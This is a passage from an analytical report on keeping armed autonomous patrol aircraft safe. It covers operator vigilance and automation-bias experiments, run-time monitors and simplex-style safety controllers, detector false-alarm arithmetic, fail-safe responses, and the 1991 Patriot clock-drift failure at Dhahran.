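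Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity, or ability to tell signals from everything else, from their criterion, or how much evidence they require before reporting one. Suppose ordinary moments on the patrol produce impressions of trouble that average 0, real faults produce impressions that average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An operator who reports anything above 1 catches 84 percent of faults and raises false alarms at 16 percent of ordinary moments. If the same operator becomes reluctant to report and waits for an impression above 2, their sensitivity stays the same, but they catch only 50 percent of faults and raise false alarms at 2 percent of ordinary moments.

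Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers blamed a stricter criterion and another pair blamed lower sensitivity. People may also look away or daydream, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of those two causes. The cause matters because the remedies differ. In one experiment, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to say when one was larger. When the researchers made large discs more common, participants reported more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Planted faults might similarly keep an operator willing to report problems, but they would help an exhausted operator less. There is some evidence that the benefit lasts, since people who trained with frequent signals did better afterwards even when signals became rare.

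Performance doesn't always decline over time. In a 1970s simulation of an air traffic control display, 48 men watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours and reported simple changes. Those watching 16 were slower to respond, but those watching 4 or 8 showed no sign of a decline. This is mildly encouraging for an operator with a handful of aircraft, although the participants had ten changes to find every half-hour.

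### Taking over after watching passively

An operator who notices a fault still has to work out what is happening and respond. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would follow) took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working on a problem to watching a machine work on it.

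A navigation decision can usually wait a little, but a patrol aircraft's dive lasts twenty seconds, so even a small delay in understanding matters. If the operator needs eight seconds to find the recall command, twelve remain to realise that the target is wrong.

The result partly supports having a person approve each attack, because the operator then has a decision to make. But pressing "accept" forty times in a row is not much more active than watching. A better design might show the operator the radar signal and the map and ask for a judgement before revealing the aircraft's assessment. This idea is drawn from the experiment but was not tested in it, and it would take extra time.

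### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

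Horowitz and Kahn found that people's willingness to switch after AI advice depended on their knowledge of and experience with AI. People with the least switched 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret this as a form of beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much.

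Switching includes cases where people accepted good advice, so it is not the same as automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. Most participants scored low on the scale of AI background, so the falling end of the curve is based on relatively few people. A more useful finding for training is that, among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

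In the most relevant recent experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
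| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which the advice was right and people did not switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched after advice from an "extensively" tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but the numbers behind this are doubtful. The cadets' percentages come from 516 rounds, about as many as 236 cadets would produce if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice. Only about half of those rounds had correct advice, so rejecting good advice in 44 percent of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected it almost nine times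 in ten when they received it. More likely, most of these cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

It is also unclear whether training caused the cadets' advantage. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with, although the difference in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the earlier experiments in 2010 and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it. An experiment that randomly assigned some cadets to extra training would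 help to settle the question.

A more reliable weapon may also make its supervisors less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the patrol's wrong matches from 5 percent to 1 percent, but operators who used to approve one wrong match in ten now approve four in ten. Wrong attacks would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4 percent of matches, a 20 percent reduction, even though the rate of wrong matches fell by 80 percent.

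### Changing a mission that has already begun

The US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that people can redirect in flight. While the Navy was developing it, Cummings and her colleagues tested 42 Navy personnel on a simulation in which one person monitored 8, 12 or 16 missiles and sent some of them to urgent new targets. Participants performed significantly worse on three measures when they had 16 missiles. Their performance also fell significantly when they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Earlier studies had found a similar decline in air traffic controllers who handled 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11.

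The participants, who were naval personnel, also had to answer questions from superiors by text chat, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. The researchers told them repeatedly that chat was their least important task, but Cummings reports in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* that many still answered every question before dealing with an urgent retargeting. People who were still answering ten seconds after the alert tended to perform worse overall. The correlation was −0.29, so this delay was associated with less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and Cummings describes the analysis as exploratory.

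The participants redirected missiles under rules and orders that the researchers supplied. They did not have to estimate who might be near the new target or decide whether the attack would be lawful. An officer who also had to make those judgments would presumably reassign fewer missiles than the participants did.

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a smaller experiment that more closely resembled the patrol. Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four armed drones attacking enemy air defences in a simulation that ran at about four times real speed. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel, and each had at least 90 minutes of training. Everyone completed one half-hour session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13, including new targets, new threats and equipment failures. The researchers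 divided the participants among four displays.

| Display | What it did | Result in the busier session |
|---|---|---|
| Text table | Listed arrival times and the next action | Overall score similar to those for the plain timeline and automatic firing |
| Coloured timeline | Showed the same schedule as a chart | Overall score similar to those for the table and automatic firing |
| Timeline with forecasts | Also highlighted future busy periods and suggested delaying strikes | Lowest overall score |
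| Timeline with automatic firing | Armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it, with up to 30 seconds' warning | Overall score similar to those for the table and plain timeline |

Now and then a superior removed a target from the list and announced this by chat, and the operator then had to make sure that no drone attacked it. In the quieter session, participants destroyed one target that they should have spared, out of about 24 opportunities. In the busier session, they destroyed seven out of about 36. The difference was statistically significant despite the small number of participants. This is the best experimental evidence that supervisors under pressure will fail to carry out a change to a mission, even when someone else has already made the decision and told them about it.

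Operators who could only veto an attack made more of these mistakes than those with the plain timeline or the forecasts, and so did those with the text table, who fired the weapons themselves. With only three people per display, the differences could easily be due to chance. But an operator who has to fire the weapon can make the same mistake as one who can only veto, if they haven't read the message about the cancelled target. This matters because many people assume that a human who has to press the button will think before pressing it.

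The veto group knew more than the other groups about the current situation, probably because they had less to do, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the veto group's display performed best on several measures, even though its users let the drones destroy more friendly targets. An armed force that judged the displays mainly by enemy targets destroyed might well choose it.

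### How many aircraft one person can supervise

The simplest way to estimate a limit is to compare how long each aircraft needs attention with how long it can then be left alone. If it needs *A* minutes of attention and then flies safely by itself for *L* minutes, one person can supervise at most

1 + *L*/*A*

aircraft. With one minute of attention and nine minutes alone, that makes ten. But the operator also takes time to notice that an aircraft needs help. If this adds *W* minutes each time, the limit becomes

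1 + *L*/(*A* + *W*).

A two-minute delay reduces the number from ten to four.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used their drone simulation and found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could supervise by up to 67 percent. The main cause of delay was operators losing track of what was going on. Even when the software fired automatically unless someone objected, the prediction fell by 36 percent. Automation can shorten the time an aircraft needs attention or lengthen the time it can be left alone, but neither helps much if the operator doesn't realise that the aircraft is in trouble.

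Average workload can hide this problem. In the busier drone session, events came in groups of two or three within a minute, and some operators became overwhelmed. One attended to two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, did not notice that one had been circling for nearly five minutes, and missed six targets. The first approach worked better, although it meant neglecting armed aircraft. On the radar patrol, neglecting an aircraft would be tolerable only if it held its fire while unattended.

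An operator who can supervise four aircraft when little is happening may need to hand two of them to a colleague when the mission changes. Planners should base the number of aircraft per operator on the most demanding few minutes they expect, and arrange beforehand who will take the extra aircraft.

### Displays, explanations and alarms

In the drone experiment, software forecast when several drones would need attention at once and suggested moving a strike. When participants were busy, they treated forecasts for fifteen minutes ahead as if they were as certain as forecasts for the next five. They kept asking for delays to tidy up the whole schedule, which added to their workload. A display that faded distant forecasts, or hid them during busy periods, might have prevented this.

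Statements about a system's testing can also mislead people. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested. The researchers had decided at random which advice was correct, so the description raised the cadets' trust in advice that was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good judgement, which it would be in ordinary life. An operator on the patrol could be misled in the same way if the display showed "tested" while the aircraft was over a coast, but the tests had taken place in a desert. A less misleading display would give the test conditions and warn the operator when the aircraft had left them.

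Explanations do not always help either. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output independently. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially in people who know little about AI. Telling an operator that a signal is "a 94 percent match" would probably help less than letting the operator compare it with the most similar civilian radar in the library. Training cannot fully make up for a poor design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the cockpit philosophies of Airbus and Boeing, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

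People detect signals better when they can both see and hear them, and they miss brief signals more often than those that last up to about four seconds. Alarms can respond to what the operator is doing. In another drone simulation, software tracked operators' eye movements, predicted when they were about to let an aircraft fly into danger and alerted them. The alerts halved the rate of damage.

In the missile experiment, some Tomahawk controllers paid too much attention to chat messages, while in the drone experiment, some operators failed to act on a message that cancelled a target. Cummings suggests that software could hold back less relevant messages until the operator has time for them, but that would help only if nobody sent cancellations through the same channel. It would be safer for headquarters to remove the target from the weapon's list directly, or for the weapon to hold fire until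 the operator had confirmed the change. Either design would probably have prevented some of the wrong strikes, even if the operator was reading something else.

### Arranging a watch over the patrol

Two operators could share the patrol in half-hour turns, since half an hour's rest was enough for Mackworth's participants to recover. The incoming operator has to catch up at each handover, so the two should overlap for a few minutes and avoid handovers when an aircraft is near a possible target. If staff are scarce, a short call to the operator every five or ten minutes is an easy substitute, provided that it doesn't come during an attack. It would be hard to defend leaving one person to watch alone for two hours and then blaming them for reacting late.

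The 70 percent figure from the Tomahawk experiment is a reasonable starting point for limiting workload. An operator who is busy for more than 42 minutes in an hour needs fewer aircraft or more help. But the figure comes from a single simulation of missile control, so armed forces should measure the equivalent for their own equipment. They should also count wrong approvals separately from late ones, because an operator can meet deadlines by giving decisions too little thought.

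In training, instructors could plant wrong matches among the right ones and tell operators afterwards how they did. The exercises would also need to include cases where the machine is right and the operator is likely to doubt it. Training to distrust computers would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who disbelieved a correct display. Training should probably increase as the weapon improves, since operators will see fewer real mistakes on the job.

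Planting faults during live missions would keep operators in practice, but it might also lead them to assume that a real failure was a drill. If real failures occur on 1 percent of patrols, one drill per patrol would give operators a hundred practice alarms for every real one. The safest rule is for operators to make the aircraft hold fire at every alarm and find out later whether it was real. Under this rule, they would miss some attacks on genuine targets. How many false alarms an armed force can accept depends on how much those missed attacks matter, which can't be determined from the experiments.

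Laboratory participants also know that nobody will die. Fear might make a real operator more alert, or might fix their attention on one aircraft while another goes wrong. Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, whereas an operator may do the job for months without seeing anything happen. Most participants work alone, without a commander who wants the mission to succeed or an enemy trying to deceive them. Units could close some of these gaps by running long exercises with teams, decoys and unexpected ceasefires. If some patrols flew with a supervisor and others without one, comparing the number of wrong attacks would test the value of supervision much more directly than another laboratory clock test.

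## Tests of software that monitors a weapon while it operates

Software can do some of the checking that people do badly as they tire over a long watch. It can also respond within a single flight, whereas the sequential test on mission outcomes needs weeks of results. A run-time monitor takes a measurement, compares it with a rule or a record of normal behaviour, and then does nothing, warns a person or triggers a safe response. It repeats this cycle, often many times a second. On the patrol, a monitor might read an aircraft's position, calculate the distance to the edge of the box, warn the operator at one kilometre and turn the aircraft round at 400 metres.

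How much a monitor can guarantee depends on what it checks. It can calculate whether an aircraft is inside the box, but it cannot directly check whether a truck is a lawful target, because no sensor measures lawfulness. It can check only things that tend to accompany a lawful target, such as the shape of a radar signal. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and IHL into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method reproduces the judgement of proportionality.

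### Hardware self-tests

The simplest monitors check whether the equipment is working. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes "heartbeat" checks, which detect when a component stops sending a regular signal, and reasonableness checks, which reject readings outside a plausible range. These checks guarantee very little, since a navigation unit that steadily reports a position two kilometres from the true one would pass both. Comparing it with a second unit would help, unless both run the same faulty program.

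Slight damage is harder to notice because its effects resemble normal vibration. Khushiyant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, tested a way to detect chipped propeller blades on a six-rotor drone. The software divides the vibration record into windows of about 1.3 seconds and calculates whether each window fits a model of healthy flight or a model of damaged flight better. The data came from 18 real flights, twelve of them with a damaged blade. With a flight counted as faulty if most of its windows looked faulty, the software caught all twelve damaged flights and wrongly flagged one of the six healthy ones.

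That is a good result from a very small sample. Catching twelve faults out of twelve is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22 percent, and one false alarm in six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 58 percent. The vote also requires data from the whole flight, so it would help maintenance staff decide whether to ground an aircraft but would come too late for an operator deciding whether to recall it. When each window was judged separately, catching 90 percent of the faulty windows meant false alarms on 46 percent of the healthy ones. The paper also reports detection rates of 81 to 93 percent with 5 percent false alarms, which are hard to reconcile with its table. Page's cumulative test took about 21 seconds to flag a damaged flight, but it eventually flagged every healthy flight too.

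### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

A monitor can exactly check a limit on area if it has the aircraft's true position, a limit on time if the clock is right, and a limit on attacks if each aircraft has its own quota. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based monitors.

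Being inside the limits is not enough, however, because an aircraft may be inside the box and already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The monitor has to act while a safe manoeuvre is still possible. An aircraft flying at speed *V* and banking at angle *φ* turns in a circle of radius

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

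where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is 255 metres. If the position may be wrong by 30 metres and the turn takes a second to begin, an aircraft flying straight at the edge of the box must start turning about 335 metres before it. A tailwind would increase that distance. Time limits need a similar allowance, since a twenty-second dive that begins ten seconds before the end of the mission will finish after it.

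*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a flight test in which a script commanded a real drone to go to a point 30 metres outside its permitted area. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. The test shows that software can reject a forbidden destination, but not that it can stop a drone that wind or a navigation error is carrying out of the permitted area.

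Checking a limit exactly is useful only to the extent that the system works inside the limit and fails outside it. Dario and colleagues used a neural network to find the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of aircraft coming in to land, and it made errors on about 20 percent of them. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approved approach and rejected images from outside it. These included 4.6 percent of all images on which the network was wrong, but also 15.9 percent on which it was right. The monitor therefore accepted most of the images on which the network was wrong. Similarly, a patrol aircraft could attack a weather radar in the middle of the box, half an hour into the mission, without breaking any limit.

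### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers cannot write a rule for every input that might mislead a weapon, so they also build detectors that learn what normal data look like, score how unusual each new input is, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more problems but causes more false alarms. These detectors cannot guarantee that any particular decision is right, because the weapon's software sometimes handles unusual inputs correctly and normal ones wrongly.

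In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated spacecraft landing. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for driverless cars that checks the internal activity of the object-recognition software for signs that it has missed a road user. They tested it on 6,019 frames of laser-scanner data, and the software had missed something in 15 percent of them.

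| Test | Problem to detect | Share caught | False alarms on sound data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittag and colleagues | Sensor noise | 95% | About 0% |
| Mittag and colleagues | Changed flight dynamics | 95% | 17% |
| Mittag and colleagues | Stuck actuator | 95% | 51% |
| Mittag and colleagues | Delayed sensor readings | 95% | 85% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Missed road user | 90% | 64% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues | Missed road user | 95% | 76% |

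The figures from the simulated landing are for whichever of the eight detectors did best on each fault. A detector that guessed at random would raise false alarms about as often as it caught real problems, so the result for delayed readings is little better than guessing. A delayed reading is old but otherwise looks normal, unlike a noisy one. Checking time stamps against a fixed rule would probably handle delays better than any learned detector.

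Small faults are also much harder to catch than large ones. For the mildest change in flight dynamics, the false-alarm rate was 70 percent instead of 17. The detector that best recognised changed dynamics was slow, taking an average of 297 of the remaining 334 time steps to raise an alarm, because the researchers had set its threshold at the highest score in a sample of healthy data. Another detector was nearly as good at telling faulty from healthy data and took 27 steps. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the delay. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that drones have little computing power to spare for monitoring.

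The driving monitor would be of little use by itself. At two frames a second, with false alarms on 64 percent of the frames in which the recognition software missed nothing, it would raise more than one false alarm every second. An alarm would increase the probability that the software had missed an object only from 15 to 20 percent. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that requires little computation, not as a complete safety mechanism. The recognition software's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects, probably because those frames were crowded and contained other objects that it recognised confidently.

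*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, counts unknown objects that the software misses separately from those it misidentifies as something familiar. Both errors matter on the patrol, where the aircraft could misidentify a weather radar as a military one, or correctly identify a military radar but miss the people standing beside it. A failure to detect people is especially hard to monitor, because the software gives no output about them for anyone to check.

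Combining monitors improved accuracy only slightly in one test. Dario and colleagues used their position check together with a monitor of each image's appearance and another of the network's internal signals. The three monitors caught about half of the network's errors but wrongly rejected 31 percent of all images. The network was still wrong on about 18 percent of the images that passed all three, compared with 20 percent of images when no monitors were used. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors currently interrupt the system too often for safety-critical use.

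They also tested artificially degraded images. In the heaviest fog, the appearance monitor caught nearly all of the network's errors, but only by rejecting about 95 percent of the images, most of which the network would have handled correctly. With a medium "frosted" blur, it caught fewer than one error in six.

These figures come from cars, runways and a simulation, so they are not estimates for the patrol. Matching radar signals is a narrower task and may be easier to monitor. But laboratory tests can also overstate a detector's performance. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods of predicting how well a model will perform in new conditions, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some changes, such as artificial corruptions, but not for every kind of complex real-world change. War is likely to produce changes that no benchmark includes.

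### Most alarms can be false even with a good detector

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of faulty missions and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound ones, and that 1 percent of missions are faulty. In 10,000 missions, 100 are faulty, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15 percent. If *f* is the share of missions that are faulty, *d* the share of faults caught and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

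*df* / (*df* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1 to 15 percent and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.1 percent. A 15 percent chance of a fault is ample reason to hold fire while an operator checks, but not enough to justify destroying the aircraft.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms far more than catching the last few faults does. If the detector caught every fault, 17 percent of its alarms would be correct. If it still caught 90 percent of faults but had a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, 48 percent of its alarms would be correct. Requiring two copies of the original detector to agree would raise the figure to 77 percent, though the pair would catch only 81 percent of faults. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent, but heavy fog could easily cause errors in both.

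The 5 percent in this example is a rate per mission, while most benchmarks report rates per frame or per window. A monitor that checks once a second makes 7,200 checks in two hours. If the checks were independent, keeping false alarms to 5 percent of missions would require no more than about one false alarm in every 140,000 checks. Successive checks usually resemble one another, so the real requirement is less strict, but rates of 46 or 64 percent are still far too high. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings in a row, but this delays the alarm.

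### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

The Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, does not require anyone to judge whether complex software is correct. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor continuously checks whether a simple, verified controller could still recover it. A switch gives control to the simple controller just before recovery would become impossible. Engineers now call this approach run-time assurance.

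The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects a human pilot. In May 2016, less than two years after the Air Force began installing it, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had to keep false alarms very rare, because a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, according to one pilot. In a 1995 study, researchers had asked pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained.

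The guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not on the complex one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore need not repeat the verification whenever they change the complex controller. This would be useful on a patrol that received new software every week, because the limit on its area would still hold after any update that left the monitor, the switch, the simple controller and the limit itself unchanged. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the approach as a complement to tests and proofs before deployment, which cannot cover everything a learning system may encounter.

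The guarantee also depends on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and fails if the real aircraft behaves too differently from the model. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a version of the idea on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the software blends the pilot's commands with those for a level 180-degree turn, giving the turn more weight the closer the aircraft gets, instead of switching abruptly. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilots deliberately tried to break through a boundary on the map, an altitude floor and an altitude ceiling, and the software stopped them every time.

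The g-forces briefly exceeded their limit by a fraction of a g, because the model of the controls was simpler than the real controls. Singletary and colleagues say that a larger safety margin could have prevented this. Although the VISTA can fly under AI control, a person flew it in these tests. Even if the test points had been independent, fourteen successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent. Still, the tests are strong evidence that software can keep a fast aircraft within a boundary when its pilot is trying to cross it.

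Other work has extended the method. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, and applied this to simulated groups of F-16s. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated aircraft used a camera to taxi along a runway and braked when a detector classified the camera images as unfamiliar. Across 900 test runs, more than 80 percent of the interventions prevented a failure. However, the researchers drew the test conditions at random from a fixed mix, and an enemy would not choose conditions that way. An aircraft in the air also cannot brake to a stop.

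For targeting, the simple alternative is not to fire. Designers could place a small verified program between the targeting software and the weapon to block any attack outside the box, after the two hours or beyond the quota. These limits would hold whatever the targeting software did, but they would not make an attack within them any more likely to be right.

Civilian experience suggests that some problems will appear only in service. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) says that developers can flight-test only a small number of encounters, because the aircraft must stay safely apart. When airlines first tried the TCAS collision-warning system in a limited programme, they found several surveillance problems, and developers changed the alerts. Armed forces should expect to find problems with weapon monitors in service too, especially since combat is harder to rehearse than air traffic.

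### Logs

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), Stumborg, Roh and Rosen compiled 565 questions about risk for the US Navy from hundreds of documents on autonomous weapons. They recommend that a weapon record its inputs, actions, interactions and outcomes, so that investigators can establish legal accountability and users can improve their tactics. A separate log would cover the weapon's history before use, including where its data, software and hardware came from.

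A patrol aircraft should record its position, the time, any alarms and any commands from the operator, as well as the software version, the signal and the match score. It should keep the raw signal, because investigators cannot test a conclusion such as "radar vehicle, 96 percent match" against a better library. Each entry can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an earlier entry breaks the chain. This makes tampering evident, but it does not show that the sensors were right.

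A strike can destroy the log along with the aircraft. If a link is available, the aircraft could send a short summary before its dive or copy the log to another aircraft.

### What supervisors can learn when the radio link fails

When an aircraft stops reporting, the operator cannot tell whether the enemy is jamming the radio, the transmitter has broken or the aircraft has crashed. At 50 metres per second, an aircraft can cross the box from corner to corner in less than five minutes, so its last reported position soon becomes useless. Other aircraft, radar or satellites may help to find it. Otherwise the supervisors have to rely on the fixed limits. If these work, the aircraft is still inside the box, will stop at the end of the two hours and can make only the attacks left in its quota.

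Every warning needs a default response that the aircraft carries out if nobody answers. Sometimes the link fails in only one direction, and the operator can still order the aircraft home but cannot see whether it has obeyed. Designers can also make the permission to attack expire unless the ground station renews it every few minutes. The aircraft then holds fire soon after contact ends, but a weak radio link would also prevent some legitimate attacks.

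### Choosing a safe response

Run-time assurance works only if the simple controller can take the aircraft somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle or a helicopter can stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft may have to circle. An armed aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, and every alternative has its own dangers.

| Response | When it suits | How it can cause harm |
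|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Lost link, failed target sensor | A damaged aircraft may crash on the way, and one with faulty navigation may stray over a town |
| Hold fire and circle | Doubtful match, brief loss of contact | Troops who were relying on the attack stay exposed, and the aircraft uses fuel it needs to get home |
| Disarm and end the flight | Failed navigation, loss of control | The wreck may hit somebody, and a warhead that fails to disarm endangers whoever finds it |

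A single default response to every fault would therefore be a mistake. An aircraft that has lost its position cannot reliably return. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions, so they barred the system from acting when a subsystem it depended on had failed. With bad navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The patrol could likewise block the automatic return when navigation fails. It could still hold fire, which requires no navigation.

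On the patrol, holding fire is usually the best first response because it immediately removes the greatest danger, people can reverse it, and it leaves time to choose between returning and ending the flight.

Designers must also decide when the response ends. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that give control back as soon as the warning clears from "latched" ones, which wait for a further condition, such as a person's permission. When the evidence is unclear, a detector may switch its alarm on and off several times a minute, and a weapon without a latch could attack in any of the gaps. The patrol's aircraft should hold fire until the operator allows them to attack again. If the link to the operator is down, a false alarm would end the attacks for that flight. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate in the earlier example, this would happen on one sound mission in twenty if the link were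 always down, and less often otherwise. That seems acceptable for a patrol that can fly again the next day.

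## What happened when automated weapons were used

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has missed a real attack in war and has also shot down friendly aircraft. In its automatic mode, it fires at whatever it classifies as an incoming missile unless an operator stops it. Investigators who examined its failures in unusual detail found that in one case the system became less reliable the longer it ran, and in another an officer gave an order without expecting it to launch a missile.

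### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that 97 people were wounded and that no Patriot missile was fired. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, traced the failure to the software that tells the Patriot battery's radar where to look. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) is strong evidence because its auditors checked the Army's explanation against the program.

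After a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and searches only a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the computer finds an object there, it confirms the object as a Scud, and the battery can engage. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds in 24-bit registers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds.

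There are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so after *h* hours the error is

0.000000095 × 36,000 × *h* ≈ 0.0034*h* seconds.

After 100 hours that comes to about 0.34 seconds, and a Scud travels several hundred metres in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 20% |
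| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 250% |

The errors and distances come from GAO. The percentages are based on Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, after about 20 hours. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still four times what the system could tolerate.

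Two weeks before the attack, the Army had the data it needed to calculate this. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the results on 11 February. American commanders had portable recorders too but did not use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The officials in Huntsville assumed that the Israeli pattern of use was atypical. They released a correction on 16 February, but they did not extrapolate from 20 percent at eight hours to 50 percent at twenty hours.

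On 21 February officials warned crews in a message that "very long run times" could shift the gate. They did not say how many hours was too long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose targets. The battery that failed had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew must have started it around the time of that message or earlier. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

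Restarting the computer reset its clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have given the crew about a dozen chances to remove the error, while taking the battery off watch for roughly 0.3 percent of the time. A run-time monitor with one rule, to warn the crew after eight hours, would have served the same purpose. Closer attention to the screen probably would not have helped, because the operator sees only empty sky when the gate is in the wrong place.

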